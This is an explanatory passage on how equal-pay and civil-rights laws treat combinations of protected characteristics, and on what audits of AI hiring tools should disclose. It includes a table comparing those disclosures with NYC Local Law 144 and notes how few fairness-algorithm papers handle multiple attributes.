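A 2023 EU directive on equal pay recognises discrimination based on sex combined with another protected characteristic, but places no extra duty on employers to collect data on characteristics other than sex. An employer can therefore be liable for underpaying Black women without having to collect the data needed to detect it.

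US state laws differ in the same way. California amended its civil rights laws in 2024 to state that they cover any combination of protected characteristics, which helps people bring claims but doesn't require anyone to audit each combination. Regulators there are increasing scrutiny of hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, listed many characteristics in its definition of algorithmic discrimination but didn't mention combinations. The legislature postponed the law before it took effect.

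### What an audit report should disclose

These gaps suggest what a reader needs in order to interpret an audit:

| What to disclose | Why it matters | Does Local Law 144 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| The groups tested, and the reason for choosing them | A pass applies only to those groups | The rule fixes the groups |
| The attributes not tested | Readers may assume that the audit covered age or disability | No |
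| Groups too small to test, with their sizes, rates and margins of error | "No significant gap" can mean "almost no data" | Sizes and rates, but not margins of error |
| The measure, the comparison group and any threshold | A size-weighted gap and an impact ratio can give opposite verdicts | The rule fixes the measure and sets no threshold |
| The source of the data, with separate results for each employer or type of job where possible | Pooling can hide a disparity | The source, but not separate results |
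| The groups that the mitigation method received | Good results for those groups may only show that the method did its job | No |

If a vendor has adjusted its tool to equalise selection rates by race and by sex, impact ratios near 1 for race and for sex are the intended result and provide little information about other groups. The ratios for combinations of race and sex are a much better test. If the adjustment also covered all 14 combinations, checks on new applicants and on attributes it did not cover, such as age, are more informative.

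Readers can't assume that a fairness algorithm was given the combinations of race and sex. Wang and colleagues looked at 26 widely cited papers that propose fairness algorithms. Only 16 of the algorithms could handle an attribute with more than two values, and only 7 of the papers reported results for more than one attribute.
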